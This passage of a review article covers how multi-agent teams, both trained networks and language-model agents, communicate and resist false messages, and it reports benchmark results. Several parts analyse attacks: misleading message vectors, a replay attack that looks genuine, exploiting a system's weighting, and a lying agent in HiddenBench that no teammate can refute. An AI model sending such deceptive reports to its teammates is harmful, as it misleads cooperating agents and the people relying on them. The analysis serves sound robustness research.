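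In the example of the already-searched cell, suppose the agent's own scores are 0 for going left, back to that cell, and 1 for going right. At full weight, a false report adds 3 to the score for left, and the agent goes left with a probability of 88%. At a weight of 0.1, the probability is only 33%, close to the 27% without the report.

ADMAC also keeps messages out of the agent's memory, which depends only on its observations. A false report therefore can't distort the record that the agent uses to judge later reports. But a true report affects only the current move, so the sender has to repeat it.

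A separate network, the reliability estimator, sets the weights. To train it, Yu and colleagues take a trained team, replace some of its messages with random vectors or with vectors designed to mislead, and label each message as reliable or unreliable. A message counts as reliable if it gives the action the agent would most likely take without an attack a higher score than the average action. Because the label depends on whether a message is helpful, an altered message counts as reliable if it happens to favour the right move, and a genuine message counts as unreliable if it favours another.

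Computing the labels requires the unaltered messages, which the estimator doesn't have when the team is under attack, so it has to predict the label from the agent's memory, the agent's current observation and the message itself. To find out how much these limits reduced performance, Yu and colleagues also tested an ideal estimator that always gives the correct label. At an attack probability of 0.3, ADMAC was considerably more robust than the same system without an estimator, especially against adversarial attacks, and it was even more robust with the ideal estimator. The more accurate the real estimator was in a task, the closer its performance came to that of the ideal one.

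ADMAC had the best overall results of the four systems that Yu and colleagues compared in Treasure Hunt, Predator Prey and Food Collector. Without attacks, it was also faster than TarMAC in Predator Prey, which they attribute to how it combines scores. But they acknowledge that when messages are likely to carry unique information, their reliability is hard to judge and ADMAC is less robust.

Because a collector in Treasure Hunt can't see the treasure that a message describes, the estimator should have little evidence for judging the message. But the form of the altered messages may help it. Genuine messages in a learned code may fill only a small part of the space of possible vectors, so a random or shifted vector could look unusual even to an agent that can't check its content. The estimator was trained on such vectors. The attacks in the final tests were different, but they also added noise,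 drew random vectors or shifted numbers.

A harder test, which Yu and colleagues did not run, would replace a message with a genuine one from another episode, in which the treasure was somewhere else. The message would look normal, but its content would be false. If the argument is right, ADMAC's advantage should shrink much more under this attack in Treasure Hunt than in Predator Prey, where predators can compare a report with the cells they have searched.

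### Protecting content in transit

Some newer defences focus on unreliable channels. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) models how channels lose information and trains agents to distinguish damaged messages from intact ones. It measures how much each kind influences the agents' behaviour, then changes the reward to increase the influence of intact messages and reduce that of damaged ones. Because this method addresses faults in the channel, it would treat an intact message from a dishonest sender as a good one.

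*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Herm, a system that builds messages from long random vectors. Such vectors are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so noise rarely turns one into another. Herm assigns a vector to each kind of object, each attribute (such as position) and each value. To encode an observation, it combines each attribute's vector with the vector for its value, adds the results for each object, combines that sum with the vector for that kind of object, and then adds up all the objects. A receiver can reverse these steps and look for the closest known value, so it can recover information such as an enemy's position from a noisy message.

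Song and colleagues report that Herm did better than earlier systems under various kinds of noise in Hallway, a foraging task and several StarCraft battles. They did not test it on Predator Prey or Treasure Hunt. The code protects a false statement from noise just as well as a true one. It could still make checking easier, because an agent could compare a decoded position with its own map. That is harder with a vector whose meaning nobody knows.

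When Herm combines reports about the environment, it also gives more weight to those from agents whose observations differ most from the receiver's own. Song and colleagues argue that these reports add the most information, which is the first premise of the argument about private information. The receiver is also least able to check them. Because Herm measures the difference from the messages themselves, an attacker that controls a sender might gain influence by reporting observations very different from the receiver's.

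## Language-model agents in tasks with divided information

Agents that use a large language model to choose their actions already share a language, whereas trained networks start with meaningless messages and have to develop a code. A finder could write "the treasure is in the third tunnel", and a collector would understand it the first time. This removes most of the joint exploration problem that Eccles and colleagues describe. The agents still have to decide what is worth reporting, who needs it and whether to believe what they read.

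Agents that train together can settle on habits, such as who goes first at a junction, and then need no messages about them. Language-model agents usually start a task without any joint training, so they may need messages to agree on a plan even if they all see the same things.

### A Treasure Hunt with a commander

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can assemble and direct a team of other models. One of its eight tasks is a Treasure Hunt on 50 maps of 9×9 cells, with walls, swamps, three types of key and three matching chests worth 100, 200 and 300 points. At the start, fog hides everything except the base.

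The model under test is the commander. It stays at the base and cannot act on the map itself, so it creates helpers, chooses a language model for each from a pool of six, and gives them objectives. Scouts move fast, scan a large area, collect keys and open chests. Carriers move more slowly and bring opened chests back to the base. The score counts only delivered chests and is their total value as a percentage of the 600 points on the map.

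| Commander | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.33 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.00 |

These scores are very low. A team that delivered only the least valuable chest on every map would score 16.7%. GPT-5.4's result corresponds to about 3,100 of the 30,000 points available on the 50 maps. If each map counts once, its teams must have delivered nothing on at least 19 of them. Developers have since released newer models, which may do much better.

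The order of the middle-ranked models means little. Kimi K2.5 and Doubao Seed 1.8 differ by the equivalent of one 100-point chest in 50 maps, and Gao and colleagues did not repeat this task's experiments to measure random variation.

The task divides abilities much as the original Treasure Hunt does, because a scout can find and open a chest but needs a carrier to deliver it. It does not divide information in the same way, because the environment adds whatever a helper discovers to a shared world state. The commander can read a chest's position there without a message from the scout that found it. A communication gap requires private information, and the scout's discovery is not private. The commander still has to tell the helpers what to do, so the task tests delegation more than messaging.

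Keeping the scout's discoveries in its own memory until it reports them would be a small change, but it would make the task depend much more on messages. A carrier would then have to learn from the scout which of 81 cells held an open chest. That takes about 6.3 bits, which fits in a short sentence, but the scout would have to send it on its own initiative.

Gao and colleagues also tested six models acting alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.5% alone and 6.0% as a commander, which suggests that having a team helps. However, this comparison is between a team and a single agent, not between teams that can and can't exchange messages.

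### Local messages on a grid

An earlier benchmark, also called SwarmBench, is closer to Predator Prey. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, gave each agent a 5×5 view, its own coordinates and a memory of its last five rounds. In their Pursuit task, agents must trap a prey that moves two cells per round. They catch it when agents or walls occupy all four adjacent cells, and it then reappears elsewhere. The score is the number of catches.

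An agent can also send a message of up to about 120 characters each round. It arrives one round later, without the sender's name, and only agents within the sender's view receive it. This limit makes messages much less useful in a search. Two agents that can hear each other are at most two columns and two rows apart, so their views share at least 9 of 25 cells. The sender can therefore report on at most 16 cells that the receiver can't see, and the prey may have moved two cells by the time the message arrives. A distant agent hears about the prey only if others pass the message along.

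Messages matter less for the capture itself, because agents on opposite sides of the prey are two cells apart and can see each other. Predators in Lo and Sengupta's version cannot see each other.

Ruan and colleagues ran each of 13 models five times on each of five tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini did well in Pursuit, but no model led in every task. Success was more closely related to how the agents moved, such as how often several pushed together, than to features of their messages, such as whether they contained coordinates.

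The agents did seem to react to the messages they read. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each agent's next action from its view and the messages it had received. In several tasks, scrambling the messages harmed the predictions more than scrambling the views. But the messages could predict an agent's action even if the agent had ignored them, because they may describe the same situation in words that the program can interpret more easily than a grid of symbols. Changing a message while keeping the view fixed, as the causal influence measure for trained networks does, would show whether the message affected the action.

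*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the silent baseline, using its own adaptation of the benchmark. It compares silent teams with teams that send ordinary messages and with teams whose agents all run Waggle, a single language-model policy. Waggle agents can also make and revise commitments, and their messages stay available for a limited time. The table shows average scores in Pursuit and in Synchronization, a task in which each agent has a light and the team scores when all the lights are in the same state, provided it is the opposite of the state in which the team last scored.

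| Task | Agents | Silent | Ordinary messages | Waggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 16 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Pursuit | 32 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 2.64 |
| Pursuit | 64 | 7.00 | 0.99 | 8.23 |
| Synchronization | 16 | 0.30 | 3.40 | 5.80 |
| Synchronization | 32 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Synchronization | 64 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 4.20 |

In Pursuit, teams with ordinary messages caught fewer prey than silent ones, and with 64 agents they caught about a seventh as many. The messages evidently led these agents to act worse, a problem CommNet also had in the StarCraft search. Crowding may be one cause. Ruan and colleagues saw agents gather in one area and block each other, and reports of a prey could draw too many agents to it. Waggle's results show that a team that can send messages can beat a silent one in this task, but its advantage may come from its training and commitments as well as its messages.

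Under the original rules of Synchronization, a team could score almost every time without communicating if every agent turned its light on in the first round and toggled it in every later round. The task therefore has almost no communication gap by the definition that compares the best possible teams. Networks that trained together might well learn this plan, but separate language models cannot agree on it beforehand, so they use messages to coordinate instead.

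### Data split between agents

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes it much harder for agents to do without each other's private information. It splits the input of a computing problem evenly among 2 to 100 agents, and every agent has to give the correct answer for the whole input. In the easiest of three levels, each agent can reduce its data to a short result, such as its largest number, and send that to one collector. In the middle level, agents mostly need results from their neighbours. The hardest level includes sorting, where any agent may need data from any other.

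Liu and colleagues tested three open models, using the same model for all agents in a team. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 36.9% of cases on average, GPT-OSS-120B in 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B in 8.2%. Liu and colleagues also gave a single agent the complete data. The table shows success rates in percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Agents in the team | Easiest level, one agent with all data | Easiest level, team | Hardest level, one agent with all data | Hardest level, team |
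|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 |

The single agent also does worse further down the table because the total amount of data grows with the team. Pynadath and Tambe's result makes the single agent's performance a useful reference for what a team could achieve with free and complete messages. Even the two-agent teams fell well short of it.

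Liu and colleagues did not test silent teams, so their comparison measures how much the teams lose but not how much messages help them. Zou and colleagues did test silent teams, in an adaptation in which agents can reach only a few neighbours. With 16 agents, silent teams succeeded in 10.7% of cases and teams with ordinary messages in 74.7%. With 64 agents, the figures were 11.7% and 14.3%. The larger teams needed messages at least as much, since Waggle reached 58.2% with 64 agents, but the baseline with ordinary messages performed so poorly that comparing it with silent teams would hide most of the communication gap.

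Liu and colleagues examined the logs to see where teams failed. In 37% of the runs they classified, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough others, in one case after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 30% of runs the agents gave conflicting answers, and in 29% an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one of these faults. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well but reason badly with it. But the most common failure suggests a simpler problem, that agents often don't notice they are still missing information.

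Sending more messages did not reliably help. GPT-OSS-120B agents sent about three times as many messages when they addressed each other individually as when they broadcast to everyone, and their success rate was higher (20.3% compared with 14.4%). DeepSeek-V3.1 agents also sent more messages with individual addressing, but their success rate was slightly lower (38.9% compared with 40.4%). Successful runs tended to finish in fewer rounds, though this may only mean that easy problems need less discussion.

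### Facts that nobody thinks to mention

Agents in Silo-Bench know that the others hold the rest of the data, but agents in HiddenBench are not told that their information differs. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) present HiddenBench in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Its 65 decision problems are based on the hidden profile, a design from social psychology. All agents share facts that favour a wrong option. Each agent also has facts of its own, and the agents' separate facts point to the right option when combined.

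In one problem, four agents must choose whether to evacuate people to North Hill, East Town or West City. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out West City. Of the remaining agents, one knows a fact about a supply truck and the other a fact about a fire, which together count against the tunnel to East Town. North Hill is the right choice because people can still drive there.

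Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, mostly from 2025, and recorded the agents' choices before and after discussion. The first choices provide a baseline without communication for the same agents, which avoids comparing two separately trained teams. Before discussion, 8% to 22% of choices were correct, depending on the model. After discussion, the average was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 21.7% to 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve.

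The baseline is unusually low because the shared facts are misleading. In a problem with three options, random guessing would be right a third of the time, slightly more often than the average model after discussion. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from overcoming misleading evidence, which would not have affected a random guess.

Human groups have similar trouble. On three of the problems, they improved from 12.5% to 38.5% by talking, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4%. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of such studies that found groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member has. An agent with no instruction to report what it alone knows also sees its teammates repeatedly confirm the facts they all share.

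With GPT-4.1 on the same three problems, accuracy rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds of discussion to 20.0% after 10 and 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. The figures are uncertain by up to 10 percentage points, so the fall may be chance, but there is no sign that more rounds would bring the team near the 73.3% it reached with all the facts. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 34.8 points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four and 0.6 in groups of seven, although the problems also differed between group sizes.

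What the agents sent made far more difference. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to share everything, accuracy rose to 46.7%. In a further test on 18 problems, they no longer left the choice to the agents and put all of each agent's facts into its first message:

| Condition | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
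| Structured exchange | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every fact in the first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

In the structured exchange, each agent spends two rounds naming one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option may be wrong, then sums up the evidence and votes. Agents can evidently use the facts once they have them. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the results for free discussion look too low. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0% on all 65 problems, so 17.3% on a largely random selection of them is surprising.

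Agents fail for different reasons in HiddenBench and Silo-Bench. A HiddenBench agent has to combine about a dozen sentences, which is easy for these models, so the outcome depends on whether anyone mentions the right ones. In Silo-Bench, agents also have to do exact calculations with the information they receive, and all of them have to agree on the answer.

### Disagreement, old beliefs and false facts

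Unlike a collector limited to five symbols, a language model can ask a teammate for its reasons. Li and colleagues noticed that the best models pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for missing facts, while weaker models quickly agreed with the group. *BASIS* (2026) uses HiddenBench to test an instruction to consider what each teammate may know, lack or believe. It also warns agents not to treat disagreement as deception, since a teammate may have different facts.

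Li and colleagues tested the effect of disagreement by telling some agents to dissent. One dissenter in a group of four raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% with GPT-4.1 agents, but lowered it from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. Dissent can stop a group from agreeing too early, but it can also disrupt a group that was sharing its facts. The dissenters had instructions to argue and not to invent facts, so the experiment does not measure the effect of false messages.

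Zou and colleagues tested a related problem, in which late evidence contradicts what the team has already accepted. A team recovers if it replaces its old answer with one that fits the evidence. Agents that had only learned to imitate a teacher model recovered in 80.0% of cases, and agents with Waggle's full training in 88.5%. The recovery rate fell sharply when agents could not revise their commitments. In the terms used for trained networks, this test measures resilience to outdated information, not robustness against agents that lie. Waggle also blocks invented reports by having a fixed program check every new record against the sender's own data before passing it on. Outside a simulation, the program would need access to whatever the sender had seen.

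Language models, too, can do worse with wrong messages than with no messages, as Zhang and Emu showed in an arithmetic test that used internal vectors as messages. But the wrong messages were drawn at random from other problems, and a deliberate lie in plain language could do more damage.

HiddenBench would be a demanding setting for testing such lies, because only one agent starts with each important fact. If the agent that knows about the dam reports that the gates will stay shut, no teammate has evidence against it, and West City looks safe again. Forced disclosure would not help. If all four agents disclosed their private facts and an attacker had a 10% chance of reversing each one, all four facts would arrive intact only 66% of the time. Follow-up questions would offer little protection, since an agent that lies about the dam can also lie about how it knows.

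SwarmBench's Treasure Hunt is less exposed to this kind of lie because the environment records what helpers discover. A dishonest scout could waste time but could not add a false chest to the map.

None of these experiments varies the share of false messages, so they can't show whether language models keep trusting a channel once using it does more harm than having no messages. They also leave open whether the defences for trained networks would work for language models. Training against attackers and filtering messages might work to some extent, but a majority vote over small sets of messages probably would not. In the evacuation problem, each agent receives three messages with one private fact in each, and any two of them omit a fact needed to rule out both wrong towns. The vote could therefore favour a wrong town even if every message were true.
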